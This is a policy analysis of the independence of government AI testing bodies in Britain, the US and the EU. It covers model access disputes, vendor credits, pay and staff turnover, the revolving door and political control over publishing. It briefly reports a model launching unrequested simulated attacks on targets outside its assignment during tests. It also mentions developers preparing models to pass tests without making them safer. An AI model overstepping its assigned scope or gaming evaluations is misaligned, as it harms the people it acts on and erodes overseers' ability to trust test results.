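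The September 2026 findings on GPT-6 Astra are the best evidence that UK AISI will report against a company whose consent it needs. According to The Next Web, the model carried out simulated attacks on targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2 per cent of test runs. The figure for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 per cent. The institute named the model and published the result on 28 September, only days after press reports that it might not get OpenAI's newest models.

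There are two reasons not to make too much of the institute publishing this result. OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters for the test, so the results do not describe the product customers use. OpenAI had also begun releasing Astra earlier that month, so the finding came too late to delay the launch. A similar result would be more impressive if the institute published it while the developer was still deciding whether to release the model.

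In a November letter, the institute criticised the whole industry, writing that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. The letter briefed the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who asked the institute to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Retaliating would have put a company in conflict with the Prime Minister, so publication carried little risk for the institute. The letter is therefore weaker evidence of how the institute would behave without his support.

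### The access dispute of 2026

Some developers withheld models from UK AISI before it had published much that could annoy them. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in May 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute could not get some developers' models for pre-deployment testing. The committee thought this broke the agreement developers had made at the summit six months earlier. Developers can therefore refuse access for reasons other than revenge, and the US government was one cause of refusal in 2026.

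On 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026) by RUSI, a British defence think tank. The order followed the discovery of a way round the models' safeguards, and Anthropic took its most advanced models off the world market for several weeks, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* (2026), a Russian-language account of a Financial Times report. By August the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access to the newest models would affect Britain.

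Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and UK AISI was not among them. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that the company had declined to submit it. Minval Politika reports that some British officials suspected Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but nobody had confirmed this. Anthropic would not comment on the suspicion, though it had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. OpenAI had given the institute access to Astra before release.

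At about the same time, the Business and Trade Committee was trying to arrange its delayed meeting with the institute. Its chair, Liam Byrne, did not mention Mythos when he wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September, but de Zoete discussed the model in his letter to the committee. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* (2026) quotes the institute's explanation that no organisation outside the US had access, as Anthropic had made clear at the launch. De Zoete also mentioned daily conversations with the company and long-standing arrangements for testing.

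This was a diplomatic way to tell Parliament about a serious loss. De Zoete made clear that Anthropic had not singled out the institute, but in the quoted passage he gave no reason for the exclusion and did not complain about it. He may not have known the reason, and he was also writing about a company whose next model he wanted to test.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appeared in Business Standard. Burnham was in New York that week, pitching the institute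 for a leading role in global AI safety.

The request put American testers first without permanently excluding the British, though in practice the difference may be small. The companies had already launched the models, so if the British had to wait for an American review, they could no longer test them before release. A senior US official told Politico that Americans testing first had been US policy for every new frontier model, whereas Bloomberg described it as a change. The institute's early access to Astra doesn't show which account is right, since the Americans may have tested that model first.

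The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The next day Narayan confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models and named one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the government had spent weeks working with Washington and the developers "to retain access".

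Narayan's example is weaker evidence than it seems, because Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (2026) reports that the institute again had access to major American models before release, and the episode probably ended well for it. But The Indian Express quotes Narayan as warning that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". IT Pro also quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, who noted that Narayan's announcements that day placed no obligation on developers.

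UK AISI can lose access because a company refuses or because a foreign government intervenes. If the US government might cut off access in any year, regardless of what the institute publishes, then future access is worth less and the institute has less to lose by publishing. In the model of publication, a one-in-five chance of a cut-off each year effectively lowers a discount factor of 0.9 to 0.72, and the expected loss from publishing falls from 18 to about 5.

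Having several willing developers would no longer protect the institute's access if Washington's decision depended on what the institute publishes. American officials might come to think that British reports harm American companies or reveal too much about American technology to rivals. The risk of losing access would then rise for every American developer at once. Rost lists resistance to single points of failure as a requirement for resilient oversight, and five companies that answer to one government amount to a single point of failure. A British law on access would give only partial protection, since Parliament cannot lift an American export order.

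### Credits for biosecurity

The British government also accepts help from the companies that UK AISI tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits for using their AI models to support a British programme against biological threats. Eastern Eye reports that the programme includes £100 million of public money for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. At face value, the credits could be worth more than this £165 million of public money. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a life sciences company, will contribute expertise.

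The credits are for the biosecurity programme, not for UK AISI. The institute's additional £120 million is part of the same wider package but comes from the government. Eastern Eye mentions no conditions on the credits and does not say which organisations will hold them. It reports that details of the new lab's remit and operations have yet to emerge.

Credits of this kind can be a cheap way to win goodwill. The collusion condition in the previous section rests on the assumption that favours cost a company more than they are worth to the official. Model credits, however, are legal and public, and may cost the company less than their face value. If running the models cost a third of the list price, £200 million of credits would cost the two companies about £67 million.

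No tester at UK AISI gains personally from the credits, so any pressure would have to come through ministers, who would have more to lose if a damaging report upset either company. In the illustration, credits worth 5 a year would raise the value at stake from 10 to 15, and the patient body's expected loss from 18 to 27. There is no evidence that anyone has linked the credits to the institute's reports, and the research may be well worth having. A more ordinary danger is that a laboratory comes to depend on the two companies' models after building its work around them. The credits would also be useless during another American order like the one in June.

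The government could settle most of these doubts by publishing the terms, especially when the credits expire, whether the researchers may publish criticism of the models they use, and whether either company may withdraw unspent credits. A right to withdraw them at will would be more worrying than the size of the gift.

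## Can governments hire enough experts and keep them independent?

The developers that decide whether UK AISI gets access to their models also compete for its testers, and can pay them several times as much. A safety body can lose experienced staff this way, and testers who stay may be thinking about a future job with a developer while they write about its model.

### What the jobs pay

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute advertised for people to attack the safeguards of frontier models. Its *Misuse Red Team* notice lists five pay levels, from £65,000 to £145,000. Each salary combines a civil service base with a "technical allowance", which at the top level is £70,395, nearly half the total. The employer also makes a pension contribution of 28.97 per cent of the base only, or about £21,600 a year at the top level.

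The maximum American salary is almost the same as £145,000, which is about $195,000. In December 2025, NIST, the standards agency that houses the US centre, offered a research scientist up to $195,200 (*Apply on USAJobs*). A second NIST post paid slightly more (*Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security*, 2026).

The EU AI Office pays less, though its staff owe little tax. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in job notices from 2025. In 2024, for example, a specialist with more than five years' experience who moved to Brussels with a partner would take home about €4,670 a month, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*.

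Anthropic also recruits in London, so its pay there is the most direct comparison with UK AISI's. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) advertises a safety research job, the closest match to the institute's own work. Built In's *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling* advertises another Anthropic job, with a much wider pay range.

| Employer and post | Date | Annual pay |
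|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, red team | September 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 |
| US centre, research scientist | December 2025 | $120,579–$195,200 |
| US centre, agent security | February 2026 | $121,785–$197,200 |
| EU AI Office, various posts | 2025 | $55,000–$120,000, lightly taxed |
| Anthropic, alignment science | February 2026 | £250,000–£270,000 |
| Anthropic, science of scaling | 2026 | £260,000–£630,000 |

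The lowest salary for Anthropic's safety post is 72 per cent above UK AISI's maximum. Adding the institute's pension contribution narrows the gap to 50 per cent, but Anthropic also gives its staff equity, which can be worth more than the salary. These are two posts at one company, and other developers may pay differently. Transformer reports that technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn seven figures.

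No government will close this pay gap. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from a think tank close to the Trump administration, puts the top of the federal pay scales at around $250,000. Governments therefore have to recruit people who want something other than the highest salary. Geoffrey Irving, who had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, took his first government job at UK AISI and argued in *Why I joined AISI* that coordination on AI was important and lacked resources. The institute also offers recruits early access to frontier models and the chance to publish, so a developer that withholds a model or a minister who stops publication makes recruitment harder.

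### How each body hires, and for how long

UK AISI's allowance lets it pay specialists much more than other civil servants of the same grade. It can also hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, though posts that need security vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain. But the allowance depends on continued political support. A government that dropped it would offer new senior testers £74,605, about half the present figure.

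The US centre uses direct hiring, which legally allows an agency with a severe shortage of candidates to skip the usual ranking of applicants. This saves time, but NIST can extend the appointment to no more than four years without a new competition. It may also impose a one-year trial, after which the employee loses the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". The criteria include the goals of the agency and the government. A tester who finds something awkward during the trial therefore has less protection than an established civil servant.

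The EU AI Office relies heavily on contract staff. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 enforcement posts in 2027, if the budget allows. Contracts run for one year, and the Commission can extend them to six years in total. Applicants must be EU citizens, know a second EU language and pass a general test for contract staff. Hiring takes months, and Transformer reports that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. A large developer can keep the same lawyers throughout a long investigation, while the officials working on it change.

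Secondments bring in people who remain employees of another organisation. UK AISI uses them, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researchers and work with non-profits. A secondment can provide rare expertise without a permanent vacancy, but the secondee leaves on an agreed date and takes the experience with them. A secondee from a university raises few worries about independence, but one from an AI developer would be testing models for the government while still hoping for promotion at the company.

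A "tour of duty" is a short period working in government before returning to industry or research. FedScoop reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the US centre should be able to recruit people for such tours. Tours suit people who can afford a few years on public pay but not a whole career. They also mean that most testers will soon be looking for work, often with the companies whose models they tested.

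### The arithmetic of turnover

In a body of constant size, the number of staff equals the number of hires a year multiplied by the average stay in years:

staff = yearly hires × average stay

A body with 100 posts must hire 50 people a year if they stay two years on average, and 25 if they stay four.

The average stay also determines how experienced the staff are. If everyone is equally likely to leave at any moment, however long they have served, the share of staff with more than t years' service is e^(−t/T), where T is the average stay in years. With an average stay of two years, 22 per cent of staff would have more than three years' service (e^(−1.5)). The last two columns of the table use the same assumption.

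| Average stay | Hires a year for 100 posts | Staff with over 3 years' service | Staff in their first 6 months | Chance that a team of four loses at least two people in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50 | 22% | 22% | 51% |
| 4 years | 25 | 47% | 12% | 21% |
| 6 years | 17 | 61% | 8% | 11% |

The final column matters most for a small testing body, which may have only four experts on biological weapons. If members stay two years on average, a team of that size is slightly more likely than not to lose at least half its members within a year. The calculation treats departures as independent, but colleagues often leave together, for instance to join the same company, so the risk of losing a whole team is higher than these odds imply.

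A fixed limit on service leaves a body with fewer experienced staff than a constant leaving rate with the same average stay. Direct hires at the US centre can serve at most four years without competing again. If all staff served exactly that long, only 25 per cent would have more than three years' service. Under the EU's six-year limit, the figure would be 50 per cent. A fixed limit also prevents people from staying for ten years and remembering why the body runs a test in a certain way, as some do when staff leave at a constant rate.

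None of the three bodies publishes its staff's average length of stay, and all are too new for these steady-state figures to apply yet. If AI follows the pattern seen in banking, staff will leave sooner and in greater numbers when the industry is booming. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) traced the careers of American bank regulators through a large collection of public CVs. More regulators left for the private sector during booms, and better-educated regulators stayed for less time.

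### Who has moved

| Person | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, then DeepMind | UK AISI, chief scientist until 2026 or earlier |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | UK AISI, chief technology officer, then vice-chair |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | US centre, head of AI safety |
| Simon Möller | Google | EU AI Office, safety unit |
| Friederike Grosse-Holz | UK AISI | EU AI Office, safety unit |
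| Elizabeth Kelly | US AI Safety Institute, director | Anthropic |
| Matt Clifford | Adviser to two British prime ministers | Anthropic |
| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister | Adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic |

The people in the table who moved from companies to safety bodies are mostly researchers, while those who moved the other way are leaders and politicians. This is partly because newspapers report it when a former prime minister takes a job at Anthropic, but when a red-teamer leaves a safety body, the only public record may be a LinkedIn update. The table therefore can't show which way most people are moving.

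Safety bodies also take staff from each other. At least two people left the EU AI Office for UK AISI in 2025, according to Transformer. These moves keep expertise in public service but don't increase the total number of experts.

UK AISI's leadership has changed often, mostly because of ordinary career moves within government. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that the founding director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted within his department in 2025. His successor, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and returned there in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Henry de Zoete then took over, becoming the third director in under three years. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the founding members, left in 2024 after two years in the civil service (UKTN's *AI Safety Institute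 co-creator leaves civil service* (2024)). The institute now lists Irving and Yarin Gal, who was its research director, as former staff. When the people who designed the first tests leave, the institute loses continuity even if none of them joins a developer.

### Matt Clifford and ARIA

A conflict of interest at another British public body shows how the government handles a senior figure's move to an AI developer. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, advised Sunak and Starmer and was the main author of the national AI action plan. He was also founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money. Anthropic announced on 2 September 2026, about a year after Clifford left Downing Street, that he would lead its dealings with governments outside the US. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, according to Dnews' Greek report *Περιστρεφόμενες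 θύρες*.

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected two days later in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She called the post a global lobbying role and wrote that keeping both jobs "creates a clear conflict of interest". Much of ARIA's research involves AI. She asked how officials had assessed the conflict, how they would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusal from particular decisions.

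Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day. Stan (2026) observed in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that the safeguards had lasted five days. Onwurah said questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

The science minister, Chris McDonald, replied on 18 September that officials had known about the Anthropic job since 31 July and had assessed the conflict of interest under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies (McDonald, 2026). In August they had agreed terms with the department's most senior civil servant. Clifford would stand aside from decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and ARIA's information would not be used to the company's advantage.

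He was to stay on until 6 November under further terms. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight. McDonald expressed confidence in these measures but also asked officials to look at how to strengthen the department's procedures. He did not directly answer whether a conflict could ever be too serious for recusal to resolve.

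The letter contains no evidence that Clifford misused his position. But officials had privately approved an arrangement that its main beneficiary abandoned within days of it becoming public. Officials had judged whether they could manage the conflict of interest, while MPs were asking whether the public would trust the result. A safety body has to both manage conflicts and keep the public's trust, because it has few powers apart from its reputation.

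Recusal also covers only the decisions officials take in office, so it doesn't stop them from taking what they know to a company afterwards. Tom Brake, director of the campaign group Unlock Democracy, told Dnews that inside information about AI policy would give a company an enormous advantage. The problem is worse in a testing body than at ARIA, because a former head of UK AISI would know which tests the institute runs and where they are weak. A developer could use that knowledge to prepare a model for the tests without making it any safer.

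### Do officials go easy on future employers?

Officials may be more lenient with companies that might hire them, or stricter, because handling a hard case well shows employers their skill. Researchers have found evidence of both.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) compared how US patent examiners treated applications from law firms that later hired them with how they treated applications from other firms. The examiners granted roughly 13 to 18 per cent more patents to their future employers. Much of the leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. That timing is hard to explain if firms merely hired examiners who already liked their applications, because those examiners would have had no reason to become more generous when vacancies appeared.

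*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) followed credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. It compared their ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. In the period before the analysts moved, their ratings of their future employers rose above the other agencies' ratings, but their ratings of other companies did not.

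By contrast, lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, were generally more aggressive in enforcement if they later joined firms that defend clients against it. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) examined 336 lawyers and 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, brought between 1990 and 2007. It measured aggressiveness by the damages recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. There was some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington who later joined such firms.

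Lucca and colleagues also found little support for the idea that bank regulators simply trade leniency for jobs. If they did, more regulators would be expected to move into the private sector when enforcement was lax, but more moved when it was intense. They proposed instead that banks hire regulators for their knowledge of the rules. This creates a different risk, because officials who profit from knowing complicated rules have a reason to prefer them.

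All four studies are observational, so none can fully separate the effect of a future job from differences between people who leave and people who stay. But the contrast between their findings has a plausible explanation. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC benefits when the SEC is formidable, and it can watch the SEC's lawyers perform in court. A company with a flattering credit rating benefits from the leniency. Officials therefore have more reason to be lenient if the company they judge is also their likely employer and outsiders cannot easily check the judgement, and more reason to be strict if many employers can see their work and will pay for the skill it shows.

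### What the studies imply for testers

AI testers resemble both the analysts and the lawyers. Their most likely employers are the few companies whose models they test, which gives them a reason to be lenient. But those companies also need people who can break safeguards, so a tester who finds a flaw that the developer's own staff missed becomes a stronger job candidate.

Testers who want jobs at AI companies have good reason to search hard for flaws but much less reason to argue for blunt public reports. UK AISI's testers report weaknesses privately to the developer, so the company learns how skilled they are before the public hears anything. Publishing the weaknesses then does little to improve a tester's chances of being hired there and may embarrass the company. Any leniency is therefore more likely to appear in the wording and timing of reports than in the testing, and more likely among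 the managers who decide that wording and timing.

Testers who publish under their own names depend less on the goodwill of any one developer, university or security company, because a paper on a new method of attack shows its author's skill to all of them at once.

A job offer is also an unusually cheap favour under the collusion condition. A tester who moves from a salary of £145,000 to one of £400,000 gains £255,000 a year, but the favour costs the company nothing if the tester's work is worth £400,000 to it. The company doesn't have to promise the job, since testers can see the salaries in its advertisements.

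A safety body would need many years of tests before anyone could repeat the patent study on it. Suppose independent testers report a serious flaw in 80 per cent of models and testers hoping for a job report one in 70 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 290 tests from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. UK AISI's first trends report covered little more than 30 models, far too few to detect such leniency from the totals.

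Several testers usually work on each model, so one lenient tester has less influence than an examiner who handles an application alone. This protection weakens if all the testers expect to apply for jobs at the same company.

### Should industry ties disqualify a candidate?

Equity is the easiest tie to justify banning. An official who owns shares in a developer gains when its model gets a good report, and may also gain when a rival's model gets a bad one. Selling the shares removes that interest while letting the government keep the official's expertise, but it can cost the candidate a great deal of money. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. The Indian Express reports that the company's value could soon reach $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023. At that valuation, a stake worth £10,000 at the start of 2023 would be worth £2.25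 million, ignoring dilution by later investors.

Few engineers will give up their holdings for a two-year post. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) lists rules forcing officials to sell them, pay caps and slow hiring as reasons the US government can't compete for AI specialists. The US centre requires recruits to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days and then every year. Disclosure deters fewer people than a forced sale, but it leaves the conflict of interest in place and, being confidential, doesn't inform the public. A forced sale is justified for officials who decide what goes into a report about a developer, even though it will turn away some candidates.

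Banning people who have worked for a developer is harder to defend. Much of the knowledge about how to train and break frontier models exists only inside the companies that build them, and a body without it would miss flaws. Suspicion of former employees can also serve political ends. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the US centre and then dropped him. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

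A narrower rule would bar testers only from testing their former employer's models. This works in a large organisation but soon leaves a small one short of testers. In a team of eight with three people from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, only five could test each company's models, and only two could compare them. The rule also doesn't remove every bias, since former employees may be harsher on a company they left on bad terms, or on the rivals of one they left on good terms.

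A government can restrict hiring from AI developers more tightly if its safety body's staff stay longer. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 qualified people are willing to join the body each year and that 60 of them have worked for a developer. Banning former developer employees would leave 40 candidates. If the body has 100 posts and staff stay two years on average, it needs 50 recruits a year and would fall ten short. If they stay four years, it needs only 25 and could still turn away 15 of the remaining candidates. A government worried about the revolving door should therefore probably start by finding out why its staff leave.

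## What happens when a government's priorities change?

The pay, visas and posts that keep a safety body staffed last only as long as ministers want them to. A new government, or an existing one that changes its mind, can give the body a different task, a different head or less freedom to publish. The US centre has gone through all three changes since January 2025. Its British counterpart has had two changes of prime minister and now has a narrower task and more money.

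### Promises that expire

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government's best plan for the future can stop being its best choice when the time comes to carry it out, even if nobody has learned anything new. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, so it says it won't pay for flood defences. People build there anyway because they correctly expect the government to protect the houses once they exist.

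A promise to publish a safety body's findings has the same weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trustworthy test results benefit a government by 10 units a year and that one damaging report would harm it by 30. A government looking ten years ahead should promise to publish everything, because it gains 100 and expects to lose 30. But if the damaging report arrives when ministers expect only two more years in office, suppressing it lets them avoid a loss of 30 and lose at most 20 in trust. Outsiders who foresee this will discount the body's reassuring reports from the start. Kydland and Prescott's remedy was rules that are slow and awkward to change.

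The political scientist Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that whoever creates an agency will eventually have to hand it to opponents. The creators can protect it by fixing its duties in detail and limiting politicians' control over it, but this also stops friendly politicians from adjusting it later. In the American system, the creators usually also need some of their opponents' votes, and the opponents ask for provisions that weaken the agency in return. Presidents want agencies they can direct. Moe concluded that none of these participants is mainly trying to design an effective agency.

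The founders of the British and American testing bodies set them up through the executive to avoid bargaining with legislators. This was quick, but it meant that a later government could redirect either body without changing the law.

In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis found that 62 per cent of the US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had been terminated by the end of that period. If agencies were created at a steady rate and all faced the same yearly risk h of termination, the share surviving at the end would be (1 − e^(−51h))/(51h). Setting this to 38 per cent gives a yearly risk of just under 5 per cent and a 39 per cent chance of lasting twenty years. The actual risk was uneven, because Lewis found that political turnover was a main cause of termination. An agency was in most danger when people who had not wanted it came to power.

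Lewis later found that agencies more insulated from the president last longer, though this may be partly because only agencies with strong support get such insulation. He and William Howell studied 425 agencies and found that those created without Congress were less insulated.

Even so, a government that dislikes an agency can change its task or stop it from publishing, which may attract very little attention compared with closing it.

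### The US centre under two presidents

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, and placed it inside NIST. In August 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the following month. Axios then reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary staff. The eventual cuts were much smaller, but the threat was serious for the institute because it was new and many of its staff were recent recruits.

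In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the announcement, he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept its voluntary testing, but its new tasks included looking for threats in foreign AI systems and resisting foreign rules that burdened American companies.

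In April 2026, Collin Burns left four days after becoming director. The White House asked him to resign after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account relayed by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic two months earlier for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced Burns.

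In May the Commerce Department took down an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times, attributes the removal to White House officials, who wanted it down while they completed an executive order.

Trump signed that order on 2 June. It gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, the power to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". NIST helps design the classified tests behind the decision. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that an intelligence agency makes this decision, not a civilian body like NIST. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides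 for sharing these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but that clause does not mention the public.

The halt to publication came about a week later. The Journal's sources said Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told the centre to stop issuing model assessments while agencies implemented the order. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group the work the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman praised him and said the whole administration was working closely together, but did not address the reported halt.

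The halt was supposed to be temporary. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop the new tests, which ended at the start of August, but the centre was still not publishing in November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Officials may have needed more time. Whatever the reason, the centre has not been publishing for at least five months, although no one formally decided on a halt this long.

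Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The Commerce Department said then that it might name a permanent director within weeks. In an August statement carried by Targeted News Service, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, objected to the vacancy and to gaps in the assessment of Chinese models. Members of Congress also began asking why the centre had stopped publishing.

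The centre's name changed again in the autumn to match the president's preferred term for AI. A NIST topic page from 2017 is now headed *Super intelligence* and was modified on 30 September 2026. By 12 October, Reuters was calling the centre CAISSI.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump had met the leaders of the largest AI companies a week earlier (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026).

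Eight days later The Information, a technology news site, reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, carried a Reuters summary. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, according to a senior Commerce Department official. If that is right, White House officials helped run the centre, with the department's consent, from around the time of Burns's removal. The Associated Press article of 8 November about staff reporting informally to a White House office probably describes a later stage of the same plan.

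By December the administration was relying on private auditors. Its AI task force met six companies on 3 December to set dates for their voluntary safety accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a review by independent board committees by the end of January. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Neither account mentions a role for CAISSI in checking the results.

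Much of this history depends on anonymous sources. The table separates their claims from what officials have confirmed or anyone could observe.

| Event in 2026 | On the record or observable | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| April: Burns leaves | Fall replaced him that month | The White House asked him to resign over his Anthropic past |
| May: agreements taken off the website | The announcement disappeared | White House officials ordered it |
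| June: publication stops | New assessments stopped appearing | Cairncross and others gave the instruction |
| July: Fall resigns | A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed it | — |
| October: Super Intelligence Force | Trump announced it | — |
| October: plan to move three officials | — | A White House official described it to The Information |
| November: staff asked to report to the White House | The White House did not answer specific questions | Two former officials told the Associated Press |

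The events are well established up to July. The motives are less certain, as are the reporting lines since October. The unnamed sources include current and former officials from both sides of an internal dispute, and some of them had a reason to make Cairncross look overbearing. But separate outlets reported that control was moving to the White House, and one of their sources, a White House official, defended the move.

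### How much did the tests matter in June?

The Commerce Department issued the June order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. The centre belongs to the same department, so the order is the best available case for judging whether the centre's work affects decisions.

The centre seems to have had very little effect on this decision. It apparently tested the model a few days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, the investor and former White House adviser David Sacks, and several business leaders. Politico had listed seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, and none worked for the centre. Fall held technical meetings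 with Anthropic and the administration the following Monday.

The restrictions were lifted in much the same way. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser, argued for terms friendlier to industry. The centre also had little part in the administration's decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Transformer's account mentions no technical condition for restoring access, such as a second test showing that Anthropic had fixed the weakness. If the tests had decided the matter, there should be some sign of one. Influence is hard to observe from outside, and a test result may still have alarmed officials who then argued about what to do. In June 2026, then, the White House thought the centre's reports important enough to stop, yet officials could make one of the year's largest decisions about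 AI without relying on its work.

### What changed in the published work

The US centre's reports had changed well before they stopped. In late 2024, the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before or around their release. The best-known report under the new name, published in autumn 2025, evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In its tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

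That finding may well be accurate, and a government is entitled to ask about a rival power's models. But every result in the report served a policy of promoting American AI, so the report couldn't show that the centre would publish a result the government disliked. Readers who see only tests of Chinese weaknesses also can't tell how safe the American models are in other respects. Political control over what gets tested can distort the public record even if every test is done honestly.

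Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyber attacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The new remit no longer covered work like a test the institute had published a year earlier, in which a model's career advice to a teenager varied with the parents' wealth.

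The change was smaller than the new name suggested. The institute's December 2025 trends report still included findings on political persuasion and on people who turn to AI for emotional support, and manipulation is still on its list of risks. The institute has also published more about named American models since the change than before. Its budget grew under Starmer's Labour government, which had inherited the institute from the Conservatives, and Burnham's government has promised another increase.

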